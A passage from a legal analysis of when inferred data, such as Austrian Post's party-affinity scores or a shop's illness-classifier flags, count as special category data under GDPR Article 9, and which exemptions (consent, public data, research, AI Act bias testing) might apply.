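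That last step proves less than it seems to. The opinion that emerged so clearly was the one Austrian Post had imputed to the claimant, and a label would make that opinion clear even if the company had chosen it by tossing a coin. So the step cannot help to decide how accurate a guess has to be. The conclusion has to rest on the argument from discrimination, which may well cover the coin toss too, provided that buyers take the label seriously.

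Austrian Post cited Jahnel, who wrote a commentary on the GDPR, for the view that sensitive information must follow from the data with sufficient certainty, judged objectively, and that a merely theoretical possibility of deriving it is not enough. The Supreme Court agreed that data do not become special category data just because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's possible politics. But it thought the point irrelevant to the case, because the claimant was not complaining about the survey results or the personal details, such as place of residence and sex, that Austrian Post had combined with them.

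The court therefore left open whether the source data fell under Article 9. An address is harmless in itself, but it arguably falls under that article once a company uses it to work out somebody's politics. The court mentioned a commentary on this question and a 2019 statement on political campaigns by the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities work together. The answer matters most where a company picks its targets without recording any label.

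In December 2021 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted the Supreme Court's reasoning and added its own test. Indirect indications of a political opinion are enough, and it should suffice that an average, objective third party can recognise the opinion from the data. A label of "very high" next to a party's name easily meets that test. The test is harder to apply to a score that only the company's software can interpret, although such a score can cause the same harm.

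Austrian Post had described its scores as an ordinary marketing classification whose only consequence was that some people did not receive certain advertising. The court replied that other people became preselected targets for political parties. The company singled out people with a high affinity for a party because it considered them receptive to that party's message. In the court's view, somebody might also put the same people at a disadvantage because they seemed close to the party, which is the danger that Article 9 exists to prevent. The marketing context did not help the company, since the buyers were the parties themselves.

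Austrian Post also argued that, on the lower court's reasoning, only certain combinations of high and low values would show a preference, so whether data were sensitive would depend on how the controller looked at them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof answered that dislike of a party, or indifference to all of them, is also a political attitude, and that any political attitude can lead to worse or different treatment. The test is therefore whether data of this type, assessed in advance, disclose some political opinion clearly enough, regardless of what an individual entry shows.

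This approach is practical, because nobody has to search 2.2 million records for the revealing ones. It also suits politics better than some other categories, since having no party preference is still a fact about a person's politics. But it is not entirely consistent with the Supreme Court's remark about vague conclusions. A large database of predicted opinions will nearly always contain some entries that support only a vague conclusion, and under the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's approach Article 9 covers those as well.

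Once the scores counted as special category data, Austrian Post needed an exemption. It relied on the substantial public interest exemption, together with a provision of the Austrian Trade Act that allows address traders to use marketing classifications of named people. BDK Advokati reports that the Federal Administrative Court found nothing in the GDPR's recitals to suggest that the economic interests of marketing companies are a public interest. The company did not raise the point again in its appeal. By then it had deleted the scores, apart from those it needed for legal disputes, so the order that remained in force banned it from processing party affinities for address trading and direct marketing without consent.

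### The question that did not go to Luxembourg

Both issues depended on the meaning of EU law. A national court of last instance normally has to refer such questions to the Court of Justice unless the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that both answers were obvious.

That claim was bold, because a civil court and a specialist had taken the opposite view on whether the scores were personal data at all. In 2020 the administrative court in Vilnius had also considered a related question about Article 9 doubtful enough to refer it, in what became *OT*. The Court of Justice's later rulings on indirect revelation and incorrect conclusions suggest that the Austrian courts were right. But the refusal was a loss for everyone outside Austria, where the judgments are persuasive at most. Had the court referred the question, the Court of Justice would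 have had to decide whether a purely statistical score about a named person reveals a political opinion.

In the civil case about the FPÖ label, the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) asked the EU Court of Justice only about damages. *TE OGH 2021/6/30 6Ob120/21x* (2021), a Supreme Court order in another claim against the company, quotes the questions. The Supreme Court asked whether a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation even without damage, whether EU law has further rules on the amount, and whether a claimant must have suffered something more serious than annoyance. In May 2023, in case C-300/21, the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough and that national law may not require the harm to reach a certain level of seriousness. It left the calculation of the amount largely to national rules.

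The claimant in that other case had asked Austrian Post for a copy of her data and could not understand the reply. She sought 2,500 euros because she had lost control of her data and had an uneasy feeling that the company held information she would never have volunteered. Two courts dismissed her claim before the Supreme Court suspended it to wait for answers from the court in Luxembourg. According to datenrecht.ch, the Feldkirch Regional Court awarded an earlier claimant 800 euros at first instance, although it too thought that not every unpleasantness deserves compensation.

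The claim for 2,500 euros raised a problem typical of inferred data. Unlike people who fill in a form and know what they have disclosed, the people in Austrian Post's database could learn that they had been assigned a party affinity only from press reports or by asking the company. Even then, they might not learn who had bought the data. The Supreme Court had referred a separate question on this, and in January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a controller must generally name the actual recipients if the person asks.

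### From 18 million euros to 13 million

The data protection authority fined Austrian Post 18 million euros in October 2019, the authority's largest fine at the time. The fine also covered other conduct. Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data* reports that the company had used, for direct marketing, data on how often people received parcels and moved house.

GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes the later court proceedings. The Federal Administrative Court discontinued the penalty proceedings, although in the dispute over the ban it accepted that the scores were special category data. The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the decision and sent the case back. In December 2024 the lower court confirmed the breaches and set the fine at 16 million euros, allowing for mitigating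 circumstances that had emerged during the long proceedings. Austrian Post appealed again. The Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, and on 24 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof fixed the fine at 13 million euros, plus 100,000 euros towards costs.

The 2026 judgment confirmed that party affinities are special category data and that the company had acted with gross negligence. The company had argued that it was not at fault. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's official headnote, *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), Austrian rules on fault play no part in GDPR fines. The only test, set by the Court of Justice's case law, is whether the company could have known that its conduct was unlawful.

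Support for Austrian Post's view that the scores were not personal data came late, so the finding of gross negligence may be less harsh than it seems, even though a civil court had shared that view. Knyrim's article appeared in 2019, two years after the company had started to collect the information, so the company cannot have relied on it at the outset.

The company did carry out an internal legal check. Its data protection manager and data protection officer examined the scores with the departments concerned and wrongly concluded that they were not personal data, so they never asked whether the scores fell under Article 9. According to another headnote, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the check did not excuse the company from gross negligence but had to count in its favour when setting the fine. This seems fair, because a company that gets the law wrong after looking into it is less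 blameworthy than one that never looked. A more careful check, however, would also have considered the consequences if the scores were personal data after all.

The check probably explains part of the reduction. The court also treated several further breaches as comparatively minor and absorbed them into the main one, which may also have contributed. In a September 2025 judgment, the court had described its task in such cases as merely checking whether the fine appeared justifiable. In 2026 it repeated only the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's general statement that setting a fine is a matter of discretion, and then chose the amount itself.

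Other arguments for a lower fine failed. Austrian Post wanted the court to consider only the revenue connected with the unlawful conduct, but the court used the whole group's annual revenue. A clean record did not count as mitigating, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof regards compliance with the GDPR as normal. The final fine comes to just under six euros for each of the 2.2 million profiles, even including the part imposed for the parcel data.

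The ban on Austrian Post using party affinities without consent had been final since 2021. It covered only one kind of score, however, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the need to deter the company from further breaches in its address and direct-marketing business was still relevant to the fine.

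## How likely an inference must be, and whether intent matters

Austrian Post's labels were easy to classify in one respect, because "very high" next to a party's name reads like a statement about a person's politics. Many other controllers hold data that might or might not indicate a sensitive fact, or scores that are wrong more often than right. Courts and regulators have used at least four tests to decide whether Article 9 applies to such data.

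Under the possibility test, data counts as sensitive if somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from it. The certainty test requires the deduction to be reasonably reliable. The purpose test depends on whether the controller intends to draw the inference or act on it, and the observer test on what a reasonable outsider would conclude from the data in context. Few people defend any of these tests in pure form, and the regulators' guidance mixes them.

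### A classifier that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose a shop has the purchase histories of 100,000 customers, and 5 per cent of them (5,000 people) have a certain illness. The shop buys a classifier that flags 90 per cent of the people who have the illness (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). The classifier therefore flags 4,500 of the customers who have the illness and 9,500 of the 95,000 who do not. Of the 14,000 flagged customers, 32 per cent have the illness.

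The seller could truthfully advertise that the classifier is right about 90 per cent of customers, even though about two-thirds of flagged customers do not have the illness. The flag is still informative, because it raises a customer's probability of having the illness from 5 per cent to 32 per cent. For the 86,000 unflagged customers, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent.

Whether the shop is handling special category data depends heavily on the test:

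| Test | Purchase histories | Flag or score | The 9,500 people flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Yes, all 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty | No | Probably not, at 32 per cent | No |
| Purpose | Yes, once the shop sets out to run the classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Observer | Usually not | Yes, if an outsider would read it as a statement about health | Yes, on the same condition |

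### Any possible deduction

The possibility test is a literal reading of the Court of Justice's formula in *Lindenapotheke*: data are health data if they can reveal something about health through deduction. German judges have come close to applying this test. In *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dismissed the seller's appeal, which ended the pharmacy dispute. It held that the customer's name, the delivery address and the details of the medicine were health data, even though it could not rule out that a customer was buying for somebody else. It did not estimate how often that happens or consider each medicine separately.

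The pharmacist lost because his customers had not explicitly consented. Placing an order did not count as consent. The court added that a seller must warn customers by expressly telling them that their health data are involved.

The possibility test would turn all 100,000 of the shop's purchase histories into health data just because a suitable classifier exists, including those of the 86,000 people it does not flag. A warning makes sense in a pharmacy, but if the shop put a health warning on every receipt, customers would soon stop reading it.

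The case for the test is that it does not depend on anyone's good faith. A regulator can apply it by looking at the data alone, without finding out what the shop plans to do or how good its software is. But the pure version, in which any possible deduction is enough, is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's doping judgment of July 2026. Under that version, the name of a banned substance would always be health data, and the Court held that it generally is not.

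### Reasonable certainty

The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used to treat certainty as one factor in whether an inference was special category data. According to Fox Rothschild's *UK ICO provides guidance on processing sensitive information*, the ICO's earlier position was that an inference drawn with "a reasonable degree of certainty" was likely to be special category data, even if it was not "a cast-iron certainty", but that a merely possible inference or an "educated guess" was not. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* predicted that it would be hard in practice to tell an educated guess from a reasonably certain inference.

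The Austrian commentator Jahnel takes a similar view, requiring the sensitive fact to follow from the data with sufficient certainty. Advocate General Szpunar came close to this view when he dismissed conclusions drawn from non-prescription medicines as hypothetical. The certainty test fits the ordinary meaning of "reveal", and it means controllers don't have to treat every guess as sensitive data.

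However, it works badly for statistical scores. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the shop's flags would fall below it, and the classifier would need a specificity of just over 95 per cent to reach it. The result also depends on who else is in the database. If the shop ran the same classifier only on older customers, 30 per cent of whom had the illness, 79 per cent of the people it flagged would have it. The same flag could then be health data for a 75-year-old customer and ordinary data for a 30-year-old. The shop would have to know how common the illness was among its customers before it could tell which rules applied.

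Oddly, the classifier is most reliable about the people it does not flag, since 99.4 per cent of them do not have the illness. If good health is part of a person's "health status", as the broad reading of health data suggests, the certainty test would protect the entry "no" and leave the entry "yes" unprotected. (Little of that certainty comes from the classifier, because anyone could have said "no" about a random customer and been right 95 per cent of the time.)

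A more serious problem is that an insurer that buys the list will treat the 9,500 people flagged by mistake exactly like the 4,500 who are ill. Under the certainty test, Article 9 protects neither group, and a company can escape its duties by using a less accurate model. A rule that protected only the people flagged correctly would be unworkable, because the shop cannot tell the two groups apart without asking all 14,000 about their health. EU law has at least ruled out that version, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta* that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

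### What the controller intends

The ICO's *What is special category data?* has set a different test since 9 April 2024. An inference counts as special category data if the organisation processes data in order to infer something linked to one of the categories, or intends to treat someone differently because of such an inference. Article 9 then applies "regardless of how confident you are that the inference is correct".

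The ICO describes this as a new explanation of an unchanged policy. That is plausible, because the old text already made an exception for organisations that intended to treat people differently based on a guess. The ICO made the same change to its shorter guide, *Special category data*, in October 2024 and kept it after Parliament reformed data-protection law in 2025.

Under this test, the shop's purchase histories are ordinary data as long as it uses them only to handle returns and reorder stock. Once it sets out to run the classifier, it is processing special category data about all 100,000 customers, because it is trying to infer something about each customer's health.

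In the British test, information that clearly shows something specific falls under Article 9 whatever the organisation intends. The ICO's example is a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y. The ICO also still relies on reasonable inference when it explains health data. A single appointment with a family doctor shows nothing about a person's health, because it may be a check-up, but one could "reasonably infer" health data from a list of appointments at an osteopath's clinic. The certainty test therefore still applies in part to source data. Where data fall outside Article 9 but other people could obviously infer something private from them, the ICO tells organisations to consider fairness and reduce the risk.

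European Union regulators had earlier taken a similarly mixed approach. In its guidelines on profiling (WP251), the Article 29 Working Party took the view that inference can create special category data out of data that are not sensitive in themselves. Its example was a list of someone's grocery purchases, which may show how healthy they are when combined with data on the products' nutritional quality and calorie content. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, quotes this passage in its *Guidelines 08/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2021) and applies the idea to a series of invented users.

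The EDPB considers a statement that a user has been, once or a few times, to a place that people of a certain faith typically visit. In the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, such a statement "would not generally and of itself be considered special category data". Combining it with other data can make it special category data, as can the context or purpose. In the EDPB's example, Mr Novak's status update shows that he has often visited City Church and attended a service there. When the church uses the update to send him religious messages, it is processing special category data.

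Another user, Mr Sifuentes, never states his philosophical beliefs, but his updates, likes and check-ins show that he regularly attends events run by the "Mind, Body and Spirit Movement". Together, they strongly suggest what he believes. The EDPB treats this as processing of special category data because there is so much information and the platform has done nothing to prevent targeting based on it. Holding a large amount of data that could support such inferences does not automatically trigger Article 9. In the Board's view, a platform stays outside the article if its processing leads to no sensitive inferences and it has taken measures to prevent anyone from drawing them or using them for targeting.

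What a company knows can also matter. In another EDPB example, a firm offers Mr Svenson a career test on a social media platform and works out his political beliefs from the data it collects. It then uses the platform's email-matching tool to target him on behalf of a political party. The firm is processing special category data, but the platform is not, because it took no part in the inference and did not know about it. The privacy organisation noyb (2020) welcomed the draft guidelines' clear position that Article 9 applies to inferred data.

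A purpose test is attractive mainly because controllers can apply it. A company knows what it is trying to do with its data but often cannot know what someone else might infer from the data. The test also excludes most ordinary records and covers inaccurate inferences as well as accurate ones.

On the other hand, outsiders cannot see a company's intentions, and the company can change them after it has collected the data. Harm also does not require intent. In *OT*, the Lithuanian ethics commission was not trying to reveal officials' sexual orientation. In *Meta*, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information. British courts do not have to follow judgments the Court gave after 2020, so the ICO can keep a test based largely on intent. Authorities in the EU have less freedom, as a case from the German state of Hesse shows.

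noyb's *giropay knows what you bought last summer* (2022) describes how the case began. A customer of the payment service giropay, formerly called paydirekt, looked at her account and found a list of the individual products she had ordered from an online pharmacy and a sex shop. noyb complained to the Hessian data protection authority. According to PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR*, the authority rejected part of the complaint in July 2022. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud and in showing customers their purchases when they confirmed a payment, so that fewer of them would abandon it. It considered Article 9 irrelevant because, in its view, the article applies only to processing that is specifically intended to reveal information about health or sex life.

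The customer took the authority to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. The payment company closed at the end of 2024 and said it had deleted her data, so the court only had to decide who should pay the costs. To do so, it briefly assessed who would probably have won. PPC Land reports that the court ordered the authority to pay on 28 November 2025. Citing *Lindenapotheke*, the court rejected the intent requirement and found that purchases from an online pharmacy could plausibly reveal information about health, and purchases from a sex shop information about sex life. It also had "serious doubts" that wanting to reduce abandoned payments could justify displaying full product names.

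By then the authority had largely conceded the point. In December 2024 it accepted in writing that data about at least some pharmacy products, such as a children's nasal spray, could count as health data. That example stretches the category quite far, since the account holder is probably not the child who uses the spray.

A decision on costs after a summary review is weak authority and binds no other court, but this one is consistent with the Bundesgerichtshof's ruling eight months earlier. The pharmacist in that case had also used the data only to fill orders, and this did not help his defence.

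In the Union, a harmless purpose does not take data out of Article 9 if they reveal something sensitive. A purpose may still bring data in, as it does when City Church uses Mr Novak's update, and nothing in the Court of Justice's judgments contradicts that. The exception for platforms that take measures against inference has become the weakest part of the Board's 2021 guidelines. It can probably still apply to data that are only input to a model, but it is much harder to defend for a set of check-ins from which any reader could already tell what Mr Sifuentes believes.

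### What an outsider would conclude

In the Austrian Post case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked what an average, objective third party could recognise from the data. The Court of Justice has never explicitly adopted this test, but it fits the doping judgment, since most people would take a banned substance as a sign of cheating. The test excludes far-fetched deductions without making the controller's motives decisive, and it probably best describes current EU law on source data.

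An outsider who looked through the shop's purchase histories would usually learn nothing about the illness, so most of those histories would stay outside Article 9. But the outsider would take an entry reading "illness: likely" as a statement about the customer's health, and could not know that two thirds of such entries are wrong. The 9,500 people flagged by mistake therefore get the same protection as the 4,500 flagged correctly.

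If the shop recorded "0.32" instead, a careful outsider would conclude that the customer probably does not have the illness but is more than six times as likely to have it as the average customer. The mention of disease risk in recital 35 suggests that the score is health data, while the Court's remark about athletes' future health suggests the opposite. The better view is that the score is health data, because the shop calculated it to estimate this customer's risk, whereas a doping record names a substance for a different reason. But that argument relies on the shop's purpose, so the observer test alone does not decide the question.

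The observer test is also hard to apply to entries that outsiders cannot read. If the shop stores "segment 14", an average person learns nothing from it, although the marketing department knows what it means. The obvious solution is to imagine an outsider who has the shop's own documentation, but it is less obvious what else the outsider should have. An outsider with every model on the market could infer something sensitive from almost any purchase history, which would make the observer test no narrower than the possibility test.

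### Surnames, postcodes and photographs

The ICO accepts that it may be possible to infer people's religion or ethnicity from their surname or from their clothes in a picture. But it tells organisations that they do not need an Article 9 exemption merely to keep such names or pictures in their customer records.

This result is sensible, but the other tests do not reliably produce it. Suppose 60 per cent of a district's residents belong to the same religious minority. A delivery address there is better evidence of religion than the shop's flag is of illness. If the certainty test required a probability of 50 per cent, the address would be special category data and the flag would not. Yet a courier uses the address only to find the door, while the shop created the flag to sort people by their health.

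The observer test works somewhat better. A reasonable outsider knows that surnames are unreliable evidence of religion, since people marry, convert or lose their faith, and a name such as Singh is common among Hindus as well as Sikhs. A photograph of an employee in a headscarf leaves less doubt. If most people would conclude that she is Muslim, the reasoning in *OT* suggests that her employer is processing special category data when it puts her portrait on its website, even if it only wants to show customers whom to call. The employer could cite recital 51's statement on photographs, although that recital mainly concerns biometric identification. The Court has not addressed this point in any of its judgments on indirect revelation.

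An observer test also requires judges to decide what a normal person would infer from a name or a headscarf, which gives legal weight to stereotypes. A purpose test avoids this because judges need only find that the controller relied on the stereotype. A landlord who sets aside applications from people with Turkish surnames is inferring ethnic origin and acting on it, even if one of the applicants got her surname by marriage.

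The case is harder if the landlord's software learns from past tenancies that certain surnames and postcodes go with late rent. Nobody means to infer ethnicity, and the database does not record it. Article 9 would clearly apply only if the surnames and postcodes were themselves special category data, and treating them that way would have unwelcome consequences for every ordinary customer list. Indirect discrimination law suits this case better because it covers neutral-seeming rules that put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, even when ethnicity is not recorded and nobody intends the disadvantage.

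### Segments that name an interest

Advertising platforms often group people by their apparent interests, without recording their actual characteristics. In one EDPB example, a platform combines the age, interests and address that Ms Allgrove provided with data about her likes and the websites she has visited. It concludes that she favours left-wing liberal politics and puts her in a segment called "interested in left-wing liberal politics", which it offers to advertisers.

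The EDPB considers this special category data because advertisers can easily use the segment as a proxy for people who hold those views. This applies whether or not Ms Allgrove holds them, and even though the label says "interested in" rather than "supports". The ICO likewise treats assigning "inferred political interests" to users as processing special category data. The Austrian courts reached the same conclusion about party affinities, even though these formally measured only an interest in election advertising.

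The legal scholar Sandra Wachter examined such segments in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020). Affinity profiling groups people by their assumed interests and not solely by their personal traits. A platform can therefore argue that it has recorded an affinity with a culture, not membership of an ethnic group. Wachter doubted that data-protection law was sufficient and turned to discrimination by association, a doctrine that lets people complain of being treated worse because of their connection with a protected group, even if they do not belong to it. Members of the group can also be protected without disclosing their membership.

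The Court of Justice set a precedent for this in *CHEZ* (C-83/14) in 2015. An electricity company had installed the meters in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town at least six metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. A shopkeeper in the district complained, and the Court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her even though she was not Roma. The company had treated everyone with an address in the district alike because of who mostly lived there.

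Platforms can reply that an interest is different from a trait, since many straight people enjoy drag shows and some atheists bake for Easter. After *Meta*, this is a weak defence in data-protection law, because a false conclusion about someone can also fall under Article 9. The defence is more convincing where a segment supports no sensitive conclusion. For example, the EDPB describes a museum that targets people "interested in impressionism" and does not suggest that this is special category data, although art lovers may well vote differently from other people. "Interested in Ramadan recipes" is much closer to a statement about religion. "Interested in Middle Eastern food" falls between these two examples, and its status is unclear under all of the tests.

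Another reply to Wachter is that claimants have less need of discrimination law now that the Board and the courts read Article 9 broadly. Article 9 applies before anyone has been treated worse, and it covers political opinions, which the EU's equality directives do not. Outside employment, those directives do not cover religion or sexual orientation either, so a Muslim may have no claim under them if a platform never shows him an advertisement for a loan. Wachter's approach still has an advantage for race and ethnic origin, where the directives also cover goods and services. The claimant must show how the company treated people connected with the group, but need not prove that the segment reveals anything.

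Several ordinary criteria together can also act as a proxy for a trait that none of them mentions. The consultation draft of the EDPB's guidelines gives the example of a political party that wants to reach elderly people in rural areas who regularly go to church and have not travelled abroad for two years. Churchgoing by itself is evidence of religion, and the full list seems to describe a certain kind of voter, although it does not mention political opinions. The Board used the example only to explain when a platform and an advertiser must assess the risks of their targeting in advance. It did not say whether the combination reveals a political opinion.

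Some harmful segments are unrelated to the categories listed in Article 9. The EDPB describes a platform that tracks Mr Leon's interest in sport across his phone and computers and infers that he would be interested in online betting. The platform also lets advertisers select people who are probably impulsive and have a lower income, and a betting company uses these criteria to find customers. The EDPB relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people. It concluded that the advertising could fall under that article and would then require explicit consent, so it did not have to decide whether impulsiveness is health data.

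## What follows when an inference counts as sensitive

If a shop's illness flags are special category data, the shop needs an exemption under Article 9(2) before it runs its classifier. According to a headnote in the Austrian legal database JUSLINE (2019, since updated with a Supreme Court ruling of November 2025), the legal basis under Article 6 matters only if one of those exemptions applies.

### Consent to an inference

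Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. For special category data, consent must also be explicit, which means the person has to make an express statement, for example by ticking a box beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose.

A patient who types a diagnosis into a form knows what she is disclosing, but a customer who buys unscented lotion doesn't know that she may be telling the shop about a pregnancy. To inform her properly, the shop would have to ask something like "May we use your purchases to estimate whether you are pregnant?", since a phrase such as "personalised offers" wouldn't tell her what it meant to infer. A shop willing to ask that could get a better answer by asking whether she is pregnant, but much of the commercial value of an inference comes from not having to ask.

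The shop also has to ask every customer for consent before it runs the model, including the great majority who do not have the trait. It cannot run the model first and then ask only the people it flags. Explicit consent must relate to specified purposes, so the shop cannot ask for consent to whatever a model may infer.

Some inferences concern people who cannot be asked for consent. If a man reads a website for relatives of dementia patients, his browsing may suggest that his mother has dementia. He can consent for himself but not for her. Article 9 protects her too, and she may not have a Facebook account through which the company could ask her.

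Market power makes valid consent even harder to obtain. Under the operative part of the *Meta* judgment, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a dominant social network can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely. The network must prove that they did. Smaller companies can also fail to obtain valid consent, as the dating app Grindr and the advertising company Xandr did.

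### Facts already in public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exemption appeals to companies that draw inferences from online behaviour, because much of that behaviour is visible to somebody.

In *Meta*, the Court of Justice held that merely visiting a website or app never makes the resulting data public. Clicking a "Like" button or entering information can, but only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see the data. A like that only friends can see does not qualify, and one that is public because the user never changed the default setting probably does not either, since she made no explicit choice.

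*Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) concerned a person who had made the sensitive fact itself public. Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist and the founder of noyb, had mentioned at a panel discussion that he is gay. According to datenrecht.ch, the public could get tickets, the organisers streamed the event, and a recording later appeared as a podcast and on YouTube. Meta had also collected data on his visits to the websites of political parties and to sites for a gay audience, and he received related advertising.

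A Vienna court had dismissed his Article 9 complaint in 2020. According to the Austrian Supreme Court (2025), the lower court saw no need to decide whether the advertisements and event invitations revealed his sexual orientation, because he had made it public himself. It also thought his recorded interest in various parties and politicians showed only an interest in politics. Austrian Post lost with a similar argument less than a year later.

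In October 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that the panel statement might have manifestly made his orientation public, and left the final assessment to the Austrian courts. But it held that this would not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as the websites he visited. Speaking publicly about being gay was not consent to such processing either.

datenrecht.ch criticises one step in the reasoning, the premise that exemptions must be read narrowly, and argues that courts should interpret them by the usual methods like any other provision. That is a fair point about method, but the result does not depend on the premise. The exemption covers data that a person has made public, and Schrems had published one sentence about himself, not a log of the websites he read. Such a log can show much more than an orientation, including when he was looking for a partner. On the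 opposite view, anyone who came out in public would lose Article 9's protection for every later trace of their private life.

The judgment also matters for predictions from public material. Suppose a man sets his profile so that everyone can see his concert check-ins and holiday photographs, and a company uses them to predict that he is gay. He has not made that prediction public. If publicly stating his orientation would not allow a company to process other data about it, it would be odd if posting holiday photographs did. The Court has not had to decide this, and a company could reply that he published everything needed to reach that conclusion.

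The Court also relied on data minimisation, the principle that controllers may process only the data they need for their purpose. It held that a platform may not aggregate and analyse all the data it receives about a person for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. This restriction also applies to data that is not sensitive, so it would limit the data available for inferences.

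When the case returned to Vienna, Schrems won three of his six remaining claims. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), Meta must keep data that reveal sensitive information apart from other data unless an Article 9(2) exemption applies. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that the court rejected Meta's defences that it did not collect sensitive data intentionally and that it could not technically separate them from other data. The court judged the facts as they stood in 2020, and Meta told the news site bbc.bm that it no longer uses sensitive data to personalise advertising.

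### Public interest, research and legal claims

A controller can rely on the exemption for substantial public interest only if a Union or national law permits the processing, is proportionate to its aim and contains specific safeguards. Austrian Post tried to rely on a provision on address trading and failed. A company whose only interest is better marketing will rarely find a law that meets these conditions.

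The exemption for research and statistics also needs a basis in Union or national law, and it fits building a model better than using one. Under recital 162 of the GDPR, the result of statistical processing is aggregate data, and controllers do not use that result for decisions about particular people. A university could therefore study whether buyers of sharps containers tend to have diabetes, if national law allowed it. A shop that writes "diabetes likely" next to a customer's name is not doing statistics. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a separate exemption for developing AI systems.

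A controller may also process special category data when necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This can justify keeping an inference that was unlawful from the start. Austrian Post kept the party affinities it needed for its disputes, since a court can hardly decide whether a score was unlawful without knowing what the score was.

Other exemptions apply to particular institutions. Article 9(2)(h) allows a hospital to predict which patients are likely to deteriorate, because it covers medical diagnosis and care by people bound to professional secrecy. A political party or church may hold data on its members and regular contacts if it does not disclose the data outside the organization without their consent. That exemption would not have helped the parties that bought Austrian Post's labels to find people they had no contact with.

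The legislature deliberately omitted an exemption for legitimate interests. It weighed the competing interests itself and listed those that can prevail, rather than leaving companies to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned.

The Austrian ruling against Meta shows that personalised advertising may fail the balancing test even where Article 9 does not apply. Meta argued that this advertising was necessary for its contract with users or, alternatively, that the company had a legitimate interest in it. The Austrian Supreme Court held that personalised advertising is a service for advertisers that funds the network, not the service users sign up for. Following *Meta*, it also held that users of a free network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for this purpose without their consent.

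### Testing a system for discrimination

A ban on holding sensitive data can make it harder to protect the people it is meant to help. A lender checking whether its software rejects applicants from an ethnic minority more often has to know which applicants belong to that minority. Most lenders have never asked, so they would have to collect the information or infer it, for instance from surnames and postcodes.

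Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allowed providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies that develop a system or have it developed. The provision did not cover deployers, such as a bank that uses a scoring system it has bought, or systems outside the high-risk class.

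The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The legislature adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

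The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 4a is in the Act's opening chapter, which already applies. According to Recital 9, the legislature wanted providers to be able to look for bias while they prepare for the later requirements.

All the users of Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
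- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the controller protects the data with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the controller documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The controller deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The controller records why it needed special category data.

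The strict necessity standard had been in dispute. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked that the processing remain "strictly necessary". According to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*, the negotiators then restored that requirement.

Under Recital 9 of the amending law, bias detection is a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the exemption in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The lender still needs a legal basis under Article 6, but legitimate interests may well be enough here. British law has had a related rule for monitoring equality of opportunity since 2018. It covers data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation but does not allow decisions about particular individuals.

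Article 4a does not mention inferred traits. It applies to special category data however the controller obtained them, so it should cover a lender that infers applicants' ethnicity. Any other reading would be perverse, because the broad interpretation of Article 9 would prohibit the inference and the exemption written for this purpose would not permit it. The exemption's conditions could still cause problems for the lender. If it can find the bias by comparing approval rates across districts whose ethnic make-up it knows from the census, it is not allowed to label individuals. If it hires a specialist to label them, it is unclear whether the specialist counts as an "other party".

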